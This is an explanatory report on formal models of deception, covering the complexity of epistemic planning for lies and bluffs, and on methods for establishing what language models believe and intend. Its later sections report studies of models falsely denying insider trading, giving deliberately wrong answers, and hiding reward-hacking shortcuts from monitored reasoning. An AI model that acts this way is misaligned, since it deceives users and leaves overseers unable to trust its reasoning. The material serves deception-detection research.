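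If breadth-first search examines every sequence of up to five actions without success, no plan of five or fewer actions exists in the model. When the agent can send at most five messages and has no other actions, this rules out every plan. The algorithm in *Depth Bounded Epistemic Planning* instead limits how deeply the planning agent can reason about others' beliefs, so a search that fails at one depth does not rule out plans that need deeper reasoning.

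Even a complete search covers only the actions and facts that the modeller included. Pham and colleagues also ran EFP2.0, another earlier version, on the coin tasks with lies. Its input language could not describe a lie, so it searched for an hour without finding a plan for a task that EFP3.0 solved in 0.56 seconds.

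## What can be computed, and which restrictions help

EFP3.0 ran out of time even on some tasks with short solutions. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, though faster software would help. How hard the problem is depends on what we ask about a deception and which kinds of action the agents can perform.

### Three problems

Suppose A has peeked at the coin, and we want to know whether she can fool B. We can distinguish three problems. *Model checking* takes a model and a list of actions and tests whether a formula holds after them. *Satisfiability* takes only a formula and tests whether any model makes it true. *Plan existence* takes a model, a set of available actions and a goal, and tests whether some sequence of those actions achieves the goal.

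| Problem | Example | Beliefs only | With event models | With actions repeated any number of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Will this lie make B believe heads? | polynomial time | PSPACE | undecidable |
| Satisfiability | Can B know heads while A knows tails? | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Plan existence | Can A make B believe heads? | does not apply | undecidable | does not apply |

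A polynomial-time problem can be solved in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that stays within such a bound, but it may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. The PSPACE-complete entry assumes at least two agents.

*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) surveys the model-checking results for beliefs and event models. Checking a long plan takes little memory because a program doesn't have to build the final model. Each world in that model is an initial world followed by a list of events, such as (t, *see-tails*, *lie*). The program can store a few such lists at a time and work out where their arrows lead when it evaluates a belief operator.

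Checking satisfiability can test a definition before anyone applies it. For example, we can prove that every liar also withholds by showing that "a lies that p and does not withhold ¬p" is unsatisfiable. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved in 2013 that satisfiability with event models is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time even for a machine that can guess the right answer and only has to check it.

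The last column concerns formulas such as "p holds however often these actions occur". Aucher and Bolander's *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013) showed that model checking is undecidable for such formulas, because they can express that no plan exists. Miller and Moss had already proved that satisfiability is undecidable for these formulas.

### Simulating a machine with beliefs

Bolander and Andersen were the first to prove that plan existence is undecidable. Their proof simulates a Turing machine with actions that change facts. Aucher and Bolander showed that plan existence remains undecidable when actions change only beliefs.

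Their proof uses two-counter machines, which follow a numbered list of instructions and store a whole number in each of two counters. An instruction can add one to a counter or jump to another line. It can also jump if a counter is zero and subtract one from it otherwise. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will halt.

Aucher and Bolander turn each machine into a planning task:

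1. Three chains of worlds represent the two counters and the current line number. A larger number has a longer chain.
2. Each instruction becomes one or more epistemic actions. To add one, the event model makes two copies of the next-to-last world in a chain. To subtract one, it leaves out the last world. Preconditions can pick out these worlds by their distance from the end of the chain.
3. The goal formula says that the line-number chain has the length that stands for "halt".

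The task has a solution exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given planning task has a solution could also decide whether any given such machine halts.

In S5 models the arrows run both ways, so a simple chain has no direction. Aucher and Bolander replace each world with a group of three, linked by the arrows of two agents. This extends the undecidability result to S5 with two or more agents. Every S5 model is also a KD45 model, so the result covers belief as well as knowledge. The S5 actions in this proof cannot give a false belief to anyone who starts without one, so the undecidability does not come from lying.

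Keeping the task small doesn't help much either. Bolander and colleagues describe a proof by Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber that planning is undecidable even with two agents, three actions and six basic facts, when the actions and goal are fixed and only the initial model varies. A security analyst could therefore have a short, fixed list of actions and still have no algorithm that determines, for every starting situation, whether those actions can achieve the goal.

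A planning problem can be decidable even when its models grow without limit. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals must attack at the same time and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Each successful delivery adds one level to what they know about each other's knowledge and one world to the model, and this can continue forever without producing common knowledge. Plan existence is still decidable for tasks of this kind because the preconditions involve only facts. Bolander and colleagues conclude that the hardness comes from combining growing models with complicated preconditions.

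### The class that contains ordinary lies

In van Ditmarsch's model, a lie that p changes no facts, and its precondition, B_a ¬p, has modal depth one. The 2020 survey left open whether plan existence is decidable for actions that change no facts and have preconditions of modal depth at most one.

Achilleos settled the question in 2026 by proving that it is undecidable. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, which we can picture as a domino puzzle. Each domino has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom, and we have unlimited copies of each domino. The task is to line up some dominoes so that both rows read the same. For example, if one domino has 0 above 01 and another has 11 above 1, placing them in that order gives 011 in both rows. No algorithm solves this puzzle for every set of dominoes.

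In Achilleos's construction, a plan first lays out the dominoes and then checks them. Each action in the first stage adds a domino by lengthening two branches of the model, one for each row. Another action ends this stage, and the remaining actions remove symbols from the ends of the two branches. A mismatch leaves a mark that no later action can erase, and the goal is to use up both branches without leaving a mark. A precondition of depth one can only test worlds up to one arrow away, so the model needs auxiliary worlds to show where each branch ends.

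The result holds for two or more agents, whatever conditions we place on their arrows. Banning physical actions and limiting each precondition to a single layer of belief is therefore not enough to make planning for lying agents decidable.

An exception is a single agent who satisfies axiom 5, and so is aware of what she does not believe. Plan existence is then NP-complete, so if there is a plan, there is a short one that a program can check quickly. This covers an anonymous rumour aimed at one KD45 hearer, since the liar is outside the model. The exception no longer applies if the liar is also modelled as an agent or the rumour has a second hearer.

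### How fast the models grow

EFP3.0's event model for a lie has six events. Applying it to the two worlds of the coin model gives 12 pairs, and five such announcements in a row give up to

2 × 6⁵ = 15,552 worlds.

The true number is lower because product update discards pairs whose preconditions fail. Two of the six events require p and two others require ¬p, so a world can satisfy at most four of the preconditions. That reduces the limit to 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048.

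Planners reduce it further by bisimulation contraction, which merges worlds that satisfy the same formulas. Two worlds can merge if they have the same facts and every arrow from either one has a counterpart from the other, for the same agent and leading to a world that matches in the same way. Merging them leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged at every depth. Contraction often saves a lot of space, but it cannot stop all growth. For example, in the coordinated attack, the chain still gets longer with each message.

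Van Ditmarsch's model of a lie that everybody hears, by contrast, adds no worlds if A's beliefs are consistent, because exactly one of its three preconditions is then true at each world. The two-world coin model therefore still has at most two worlds after any number of announcements.

### What each restriction can express

The table follows the classification in Bolander and colleagues' survey, updated with Achilleos's result. The last column gives examples of deceptions that can still be expressed.

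| Preconditions | Changes to facts | Plan existence | Deceptions it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | none | PSPACE-complete | false statements by an outsider, or by a speaker who always knows the truth |
| Facts only | new values depend on facts | decidable | also secret changes, such as turning the coin over unseen |
| Facts only | new values may depend on beliefs | undecidable | lies and bluffs by agents, with their beliefs copied into facts |
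| Depth at most 1 | none | undecidable | lies and bluffs about facts, including whispers |
| Depth at most 1 | new values depend on facts | undecidable | these lies and bluffs, and secret changes |
| Depth at most 2 | none | undecidable | also lies about what somebody else believes |
| At most one can hold at any world | none | NP-complete | lies and bluffs that everybody notices |
| At most one can hold at any world | allowed | PSPACE-complete | the same, with changes to facts that everybody notices |
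| Any, with a limit on plan length | allowed | PSPACE-complete | all of these, if the plan is short enough |

The first row excludes the natural definition of a lie, because the precondition B_A tails is not a fact about the coin. We can sometimes replace this precondition with a fact about the coin. After A has peeked, she believes tails at the world where the coin is tails up and heads at the other, so "the coin is tails up" selects the same world as "A believes tails", and the update gives the same result as before.

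This substitution goes wrong if A has not looked at the coin. She can tell whether she is performing *lie* or *truth*, and in the new model a false announcement of heads is possible only when the coin is tails up. She would therefore learn which face is up by noticing that she was lying. Bolander and colleagues also note that the same actions in this class leave everyone with the same beliefs in any order. The first row therefore cannot represent the many deceptions that depend on preparation, such as getting B's attention before speaking.

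### Storing beliefs as facts

The second row allows a better encoding, in which the *see-tails* event sets a new fact, "A has seen tails", and *lie* has that fact as its precondition, so A has to peek before she can lie. Signalling to B and opening the box also change only facts, so the whole coin-room plan fits this class, at least with credulous hearers.

For such tasks, the survey describes an algorithm that builds a finite automaton accepting exactly the plans that work. If only facts determine which event can happen next, the automaton needs to track only the current facts as it reads a sequence of events. If it accepts no plan, an auditor can be sure that no plan of any length works. But the published algorithms can be extremely slow. They are non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds their running time.

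The stored fact records how A got her belief, not the belief itself. If C later persuades her that the coin is heads up and she sincerely says so, the model will count her statement as a lie because she saw tails. The modeller can add an event that corrects the record. But whether C persuades her may depend on what she already believes, and a precondition about that needs a belief operator.

Copying the belief directly, with a postcondition that makes the stored fact true whenever B_A tails is true, puts the task in the third row, which is undecidable. Bolander and colleagues prove that every planning task can be rewritten in this form. Before each original action, extra actions evaluate the belief formulas it uses and store the answers as facts, so the original action depends only on those facts. This simplifies the preconditions without making the problem easier.

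Adding truthful public announcements about what somebody believes, such as "A knows which face is up", is enough to make the case in the second row undecidable.

### When everybody notices

An action is separable if the preconditions of its events exclude one another. Applying one cannot make the model grow, because each world pairs with at most one event. If the action also changes no facts, it can only remove worlds or arrows, or leave the model as it was. A shortest plan made of such actions therefore never has more steps than the initial model has worlds, arrows and true facts combined. Before anyone looks at the coin, the model has two worlds, four arrows for each of the three agents, and one true fact, "tails", at one of the worlds, so the limit is 15 steps.

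Van Ditmarsch's announcements fit this class if we add the requirement that A's beliefs are consistent. Without it, an earlier update could remove all of A's arrows. She would then believe both p and ¬p, and the preconditions of *truth* and *lie* would both hold. His version for a sceptical hearer also fits, since the hearer either considers p possible or believes ¬p.

The class can therefore represent a liar's beliefs exactly, including the difference between a lie and a bluff. However, it cannot represent an action that somebody fails to notice. If C does not notice the announcement, the event model needs a *nothing* event, whose precondition is always true and so overlaps with all the others. The class excludes whispers, secret peeks and unseen changes to the coin for the same reason. These are among the most useful means of deception, and Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that their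 classification has no separate class for private communication, which matters for security.

The NP and PSPACE bounds also hold if at most one event of any action applies at each world a plan can reach. This is hard to check in advance, but a planner can start searching as though the condition holds and stop if a model gets bigger.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

The planner in *Depth Bounded Epistemic Planning* allows all actions but ignores beliefs nested more deeply than a bound b. After each action, it replaces the current model with a smallest model that satisfies the same formulas of modal depth up to b. For example, suppose b arrows join b + 1 worlds in a chain, and tails is true at all of them. No formula of modal depth up to b can distinguish the first world from a single tails world with an arrow to itself, so that single world can replace the whole chain.

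This loses information, and the algorithm keeps track of how much:

1. Set b to the modal depth of the goal.
2. Search breadth-first, shrinking the model after each action.
3. Once shrinking has lost information, subtract the modal depth of each later action from the number of levels that are still reliable. Abandon the branch if this number would fall below the depth of the goal.
4. If the search finds no plan, increase b by one and try again.

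Suppose b is 4, the goal is for B to believe heads, and the goal and each lie have depth one. After the first loss of information, the planner can consider three more lies on that branch before it has to stop. Actions whose preconditions and effects mention only facts use no levels.

Any plan that this method returns solves the original task, and if a solution exists, some value of b is large enough to find it. However, the full procedure cannot report that a task has no solution, because b has no upper limit and the search runs forever.

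The worst-case running time is also high. The problem is complete for (b + 1)-EXPTIME, so b = 1 already allows doubly exponential time, and each further level adds another exponential. The algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents and basic facts, so for a given bound the extreme growth comes from those two numbers, and adding actions to a small domain increases the running time much less.

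Bolander, Burigana and Montali implemented the method in a planner called DAEDALUS and compared it with EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks from the literature. *Depth Bounded Epistemic Planning* reports that DAEDALUS performed better. The result is encouraging for epistemic planning, but it is only indirect evidence about deception because EFP 2.0 cannot handle lies.

### Translating beliefs for a classical planner

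Another approach turns nested beliefs into ordinary facts before the search begins. A classical planner can then treat "B believes heads" much as it treats "the box is open". Classical planners are fast and mature, and their searches can be guaranteed to end.

The translation needs a limit on how deeply beliefs are nested. With three agents and one coin, there are 26 sentences consisting of "heads" or "tails" preceded by up to two belief operators. Allowing up to four operators gives 242. The longer list still omits beliefs that join possibilities with "or", such as B's belief after the peek that A knows which face is up.

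The survey compares three methods of this kind, each of which restricts the models or the actions:

- Muise and colleagues allow actions with a single event whose effects can depend on conditions. The translated task can be exponentially larger than the original.
- Cooper and colleagues have a similar restriction on actions but add facts of the form "A knows whether p", which capture what B learns from watching the peek.
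- Kominis and Geffner allow public announcements, public changes to facts, and announcements to a group while the others know only that the group is learning whether something is true. Their translation grows only polynomially.

The third method needs the least computation, but its actions cannot create a false belief if nobody has one at the start. It can still be used to find ways to keep someone ignorant, so it suits some kinds of withholding better than it suits lying. In a translation that lets actions switch belief facts on and off directly, a lie is easy to write as an action that requires "A believes tails" and adds "B believes heads". But the modeller has to state how B will react, which product update would compute from the model. She also has to add the consequences for beliefs about beliefs, such as B coming to believe that A believes heads. If she forgets one, the planner may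 miss a deception or find one that would not work.

When a classical planner proves that a translated task has no solution, the proof covers only the beliefs and actions that survived the translation.

### Learned heuristics

EFP3.0's heuristic does not account for preparatory steps. Since 2025, researchers have instead trained graph neural networks to estimate the distance to the goal. Epistemic models suit these networks because they are graphs, with worlds labelled by facts and arrows labelled by agents' names. The networks learn from tasks that a slower planner has solved.

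A network could in principle learn that signalling to B is progress towards deceiving him, but it is likely to learn this only if its training tasks include similar deceptions. A network trained on cooperative tasks, where agents share accurate information, might rank the first steps of a lie as unhelpful.

Bad estimates from a learned heuristic don't affect whether a plan is correct, and replaying the plan in the original model still checks it. But as with EFP3.0's heuristic, they can lead to an unnecessarily long plan or keep the search from ever reaching a solution. A learned heuristic is therefore useful for finding deceptions, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exist.

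### Choosing a restriction

If the situation limits the number of steps, as when a negotiation lasts five rounds or a chatbot may send ten messages, that limit is the best restriction to start with. The model can still include whispers, bluffs and secret actions, and a complete search determines whether a plan exists within the limit. The search may still take too long. With ten possible messages per turn, there are 100,000 sequences over five turns and ten billion over ten.

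Separable actions are a better choice when there is no natural limit but everyone notices every action, as in a public debate or a group chat where every participant reads every message. The answer then covers plans of any length, and the speaker's beliefs need no special encoding.

When secrecy is essential, it is worth checking whether a few stored facts can replace the belief conditions. This works best if agents can learn things in only a few ways, such as by opening a particular file. For a small domain, the automaton method could then rule out every plan. If an agent's beliefs depend on whom she trusts and what she has heard, storing them as facts is likely to introduce mistakes, and depth-bounded search is safer. It will find real deceptions, but finding none does not rule out plans that need deeper reasoning.

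Translation to classical planning makes sense when only a few beliefs need tracking and speed matters more than detail, for example when screening many versions of a product's sales script. Any plan the classical planner finds should then be replayed in the full epistemic model, where the update determines the hearer's reaction.

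## Establishing what a language model believes and intends

After A peeks at the coin, she believes tails because the update removed her arrow to heads. It is much less clear how to draw the arrows for a language model. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for each possible next word or word fragment, and a sampling rule picks one. Nothing in this process obviously corresponds to a set of worlds the model considers possible.

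Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, although the product sheet in the chatbot's instructions lists the phone as not waterproof. The transcript would be the same whether the chatbot believed the sheet and lied, believed the phone was waterproof and made a mistake, or had no belief either way and bluffed.

### Four sources of evidence

| Evidence | What to do with the chatbot | What this assumes |
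|---|---|---|
| Answers in a neutral setting | ask about the phone outside any sales conversation | the answer is sincere, and the belief is the same during a sale |
| Adaptation to information | change the product sheet and see what else changes | the model treats the sheet as information, and its behaviour depends on it |
| Written reasoning | read the text it generates before answering | whatever drives the answer appears in that text |
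| Internal states | train a classifier on the numbers inside the network | the classifier detects belief and not something that usually accompanies it |

The easiest way to establish what a language model believes is to ask it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think this is often enough if the model's answers agree when the question is reworded. But a model that is maintaining a lie may also lie when questioned about it. The investigator then has to ask in a different setting and assume that the model holds the same belief in both.

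Reading a model's internal states avoids relying on what it says. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues that recovers knowledge from a network's activations, and work by Mendozza and Søgaard that changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. However, testing a deception detector based on internal states requires examples labelled as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough reliable ones. Labelling an example requires some other method of establishing what the model believed, and any weaknesses in that method also affect the detector.

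### Belief as a difference in behaviour

The causal account developed by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli relies on how behaviour adapts to information. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect whose variables are chance events, decisions and payoffs. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it, an agent believes p if:

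1. she acts as though she had observed that p is true;
2. she would have acted differently if she had observed that p is false.

They illustrate this with a war game. A's army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. A knows which it is, but B does not. A either defends or retreats, and B sees this before deciding whether to attack. B gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. A gets 2 points if B does not attack, and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

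Suppose B attacks only if A retreats.

| A's army | A's action | B's response | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | defends | does not attack | 3 | 1 |
| strong | retreats | attacks | 0 | 0 |
| weak | defends | does not attack | 2 | 0 |
| weak | retreats | attacks | 1 | 1 |

A does best by always defending. B cannot improve on his own policy either, because a defending army is strong nine times out of ten.

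Suppose the army is weak. B sees it defend and does not attack. He would also not have attacked if he had observed that the army was strong, but he would have attacked if he had observed that it was weak. So by the definition, he falsely believes that the army is strong.

An agent intends an outcome if she would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. If B were certain not to attack, A would earn 3 points every time by defending when strong and retreating when weak, but an average of only 2.9 by always defending. She would therefore switch to the honest policy, so by always defending she intends to stop B from attacking.

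A deceives B about p if she intentionally causes his decision, he falsely believes p, and she does not believe p. All three conditions hold when the army is weak. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests these conditions in every setting of a game, and used it to reject deceptive policies during training. This worked in two very small games, but they acknowledge that testing every setting may be infeasible in realistic games.

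### Where the causal and possible-worlds accounts disagree

The two accounts disagree about both players. In an epistemic model, A believes her army is weak because she has seen that it is. In the causal account, she has no belief about its strength, because she defends whatever she observes and so fails the second condition. B can work out that A would defend with either army, so in an epistemic model he has arrows to both possibilities and no false belief. In the causal account, he falsely believes the army is strong, because he acts as though it were. Ranking the strong world as more plausible in the epistemic model would make the two accounts agree about B but not about A.

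A's case is the more worrying one for lie detection. If the chatbot calls every phone waterproof whatever the product sheet lists, its sales talk is no evidence of what it believes about any of them. The most indiscriminate liar would therefore be mistaken for a bluffer. The remedy is to look at another decision that depends on p. A might send for reinforcements only when her army is weak, and the chatbot might recommend a different phone to someone who asks what to take kayaking.

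The accounts also differ in what can be believed. In the causal account, p must be about the variables of the game, so the account cannot directly express B_A B_B p. This excludes the example of the crime boss, who wants the undercover agent to have a false belief about what the boss believes. Agents in an epistemic model also believe every tautology, whereas by the causal test they believe none, because nobody can observe a tautology to be false.

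The causal test is a reasonable way to establish B_a p, but it does not justify using dynamic epistemic logic to work out what follows. KD45 assumes that the model believes everything p implies and is aware of all its beliefs, and the test supports neither assumption. Language models sometimes deny having abilities that they show in other conversations. Belardinelli and Zhang's models avoid the second assumption but not the first.

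### Intention as a reason for acting

In Sakama and colleagues' logic, the modeller supplies the speaker's intentions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that this makes such logics unsuitable for assessing machine-learning systems. They propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would become just as good for her once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

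For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it down if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

We could specify that the customer will go on believing the phone is waterproof whatever the chatbot answers. If the chatbot then no longer prefers the false answer, it gave that answer to produce the belief. The chatbot may have several reasons, such as making the sale and sounding agreeable, and removing one might not change its answer. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice.

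The result also depends on which alternative we compare the behaviour with. In the war game, we could compare always defending with always retreating. Always retreating earns A only 2.1 points on average, even with a guarantee that B will not attack, so she would not switch and the test finds no intention. An investigator therefore needs to compare the suspicious behaviour with a sensible honest alternative.

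Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention agrees with their definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals only if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it responds to every relevant change in the way that benefits it most, and it must change its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models don't meet these conditions, because their answers can change with the wording of a question. An investigator therefore has to repeat the test with many wordings before treating a change of answer as evidence of intention.

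### Role-play and unstable beliefs

Testing a model's belief in one setting is useful only if the model has the same belief in the conversation under investigation. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it falsely said it was Qwen, and comparing that statement with its answers in a neutral setting would wrongly classify the statement as a lie.

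The evidence suggests a change of belief, but obedience could explain much of it. An instruction to pretend allows the model to step out of character, whereas "you are Qwen" does not, so a model that followed both instructions literally would also keep up the identity for longer under the second.

Other prompts seem to make the model act a part. In a scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks it whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that they were, but it also narrated its own posture and tone of voice. In these scenarios, the model almost always dropped the persona when told it could stop role-playing. When Smith and colleagues asked who would write such prompts, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks a false line does not lie to the audience, so the formula for a lie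 may not apply here. However, Smith and colleagues point out that a model may consider whether a scenario is realistic only because it is asked.

Instructions can also produce false answers. In another test, the user said that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help him make a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing him. An investigator who recorded only the letter would call this deception. The explanation makes it look more like a compromise between refusing and following the requested format, or like an attempt to deceive by a model that could not leave out its usual disclaimer.

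### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chatbot wrote in its reasoning that the phone was not waterproof and that it planned to tell the customer otherwise, we would have good evidence of both belief and intention. Smith and colleagues accepted that labels based on such statements were sound for the models of 2025. The absence of a stated plan is much weaker evidence that the model had none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which hints often changed a model's answer, but the model acknowledged this in its reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

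Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was getting much better when it was getting worse.

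This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Still, in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. This is not evidence that the model intended to hide anything, because training that rewards silence about shortcuts can produce silence without any plan to deceive readers.

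A model's reasoning may also become misleading without a direct penalty on it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Written reasoning can therefore be evidence that a model holds a belief, but a lack of incriminating reasoning should count only as weak evidence that it doesn't.

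### The ape-language comparison

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She could have been inventing a compound word for the swan or signing separately for the water and the bird. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes like this without working out how often they would occur by chance.

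The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. The data fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim had learned to get what he wanted by signing more or less at random until somebody responded.

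Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming, including reliance on striking transcripts, missing control conditions and mentalistic language where plainer descriptions would do. They do not conclude that models cannot scheme, and they call for better experiments because the risk may be serious. Their comparison concerns standards of evidence and gives no reason to think that language models are as limited as Nim. Researchers can also return a model to exactly the same state and change one sentence of its input, which Terrace could not do with a chimpanzee.

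A learned reflex is often a simpler explanation for apparent deception than an intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, a learned reflex is more likely. Researchers can apply the same idea to a language model by varying what the hearer knows.

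### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Shkolnikov did this as part of a wider attempt to separate deceptive outputs from the mechanisms that produce them. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and not admit it, which would look like deceit even though the second coin has no connection with what anyone will believe. Shkolnikov named four mistakes researchers can make when they infer a mechanism from an output, and tested for them in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

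*Deferred commitment* is treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. The models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model was in the same state every time. When asked afterwards which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten, so no run contained a hidden choice to remember. When the instructions supplied a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. An investigator who accuses a model of changing its answer therefore needs to show that the model had already made a choice.

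*Selection misattribution* is treating an answer as the one the model preferred when the sampling rule happened to pick a less likely one. Shkolnikov asked models questions about a log they could see. When the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, even though the models often scored the true answer higher. Sakama and colleagues' logic would not count such a slip as a lie, because in that logic all communication is intentional.

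*Utility misattribution* is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that misleading the hearer contributed to the preference. In the main experiment, a simulated trading agent called Alpha has traded on a tip about a merger, and its manager Amy asks whether it had non-public information. With no money at stake, the preference for a false denial was stronger when Amy did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of this difference depended heavily on how Shkolnikov framed the question. With a positive framing it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with a negative framing it was 8 and 1.

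This is the best evidence here that a hearer's beliefs can affect whether a model deceives her. It is not conclusive, because the version in which Amy knows also repeats that the news was not public, and that repetition could make an admission more likely. A follow-up that varied the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

The goal stated in a prompt is a poor guide to a model's intention. Telling the models that Alpha wanted to maximise returns made them conceal more, even when concealment would lose money. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models scored below the required standard on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs.

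*Emergence misattribution* means assuming that a deceptive strategy originated in the model when it may have come from the prompt or the training data. Compared with giving the models only a motive, giving them an explicit tactic for concealing the tip increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 48 points and Qwen's by 24. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a model deceiving to pursue its own goal.

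That may be true, but a lie does not require the goal to originate with the liar. An employee who lies because his manager told him to is still lying, and the formula covers only what he believes and intends. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside. The goal's origin matters for deciding whom to blame and whether the model would behave this way under other instructions, but it should not prevent anyone from writing B_a p or I_a B_b p.

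### When attribution is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a more general reply to the sceptics. On this view, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief reliably predicts what it does, and we don't also have to find the belief inside the system. For example, we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this helps us predict its moves.

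This standard is stricter than it may seem. Attributing an intention to the coin-tossing program predicts its reports no better than the odds do, so the attribution adds nothing. Attributing a plan to the dog is justified only if it predicts behaviour that a reflex would not, such as giving up when the owner is sceptical. Predictive success is a weaker test when two attributions predict the same behaviour, as "believes it is Qwen" and "obeys the instruction to be Qwen" do for most questions. Smith and colleagues suggest that for current models there may sometimes be no fact that settles which attribution is right.

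For the chatbot, with p standing for "the phone is waterproof", the following evidence would together be enough to write B_a ¬p:

1. Copy the conversation up to just before the statement and run every test on fresh copies, so that later turns cannot have changed the belief.
2. Ask about the phone in many wordings, and set tasks whose best answer depends on p, such as choosing a phone for a kayaking trip. Nearly all the copies should act as though the phone is not waterproof.
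3. Change the product sheet to list the phone as waterproof. The answers to the tasks should change with it.
4. Invite the model to drop any role it is playing. The answers should stay the same.

Each question adds text and so changes the model's state. The tests therefore show what the model was disposed to do at that point, rather than uncovering a stored sentence. On the predictive view, belief is just this disposition. The attribution applies only to the sentence tested, that model and that point in the conversation.

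To justify writing I_a B_b p as well, an investigator would have to vary what the customer knows or will believe. If the chatbot intends the customer to believe p, its preference for the false answer should weaken when the customer already knows the truth or is certain to believe p whatever the chatbot answers. These results should hold across different wordings, as Shkolnikov's did only in part.

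If the tests fail, the chatbot was not necessarily bluffing, because it may have a belief about p that the investigator could not find. It is better to leave open what the chatbot believes and consider all three possibilities, that it lied, bluffed or made a mistake. Some conclusions are the same in all three. For example, if the customer accepted the claim and the phone is not waterproof, she has a false belief.

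## Checking a recorded conversation for manipulation

To check a recorded conversation, an investigator replays it in an epistemic model one message at a time, working out what everyone believed before and after each message. Sakama and colleagues define lies, bluffs, withholding and half-truths, but leave detecting dishonest agents to future research. The following procedure combines their formulas with van Ditmarsch's updates.

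1. Record who received each message, who else heard it, and who was aware of that.
2. Build an initial model of the facts and of what everyone believed before the conversation.
3. Translate the next message into a sentence p, and draw the arrows between the events *truth*, *lie* and *bluff* to match what each person could tell about the message.
4. Check what the speaker believed about p, which settles which of the three events occurred. Then test the conditions for withholding and half-truth.
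5. Apply the update and check whether anyone now has a false belief.
6. Return to step 3 for the next message.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because a successful half-truth makes one of its own conditions false. Before speaking, the speaker must not believe that the hearer has drawn the false conclusion, but afterwards the speaker usually does.

*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) studies this calculation as a model of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. The calculation is a form of model checking, so it is much easier than searching for a plan. An investigator who was not present can mark several worlds in the initial model as possibly actual. If she cannot establish whether somebody overheard a phone call, she can keep both possibilities and report only the verdicts that hold in both.

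### A half-truth and an honest mistake

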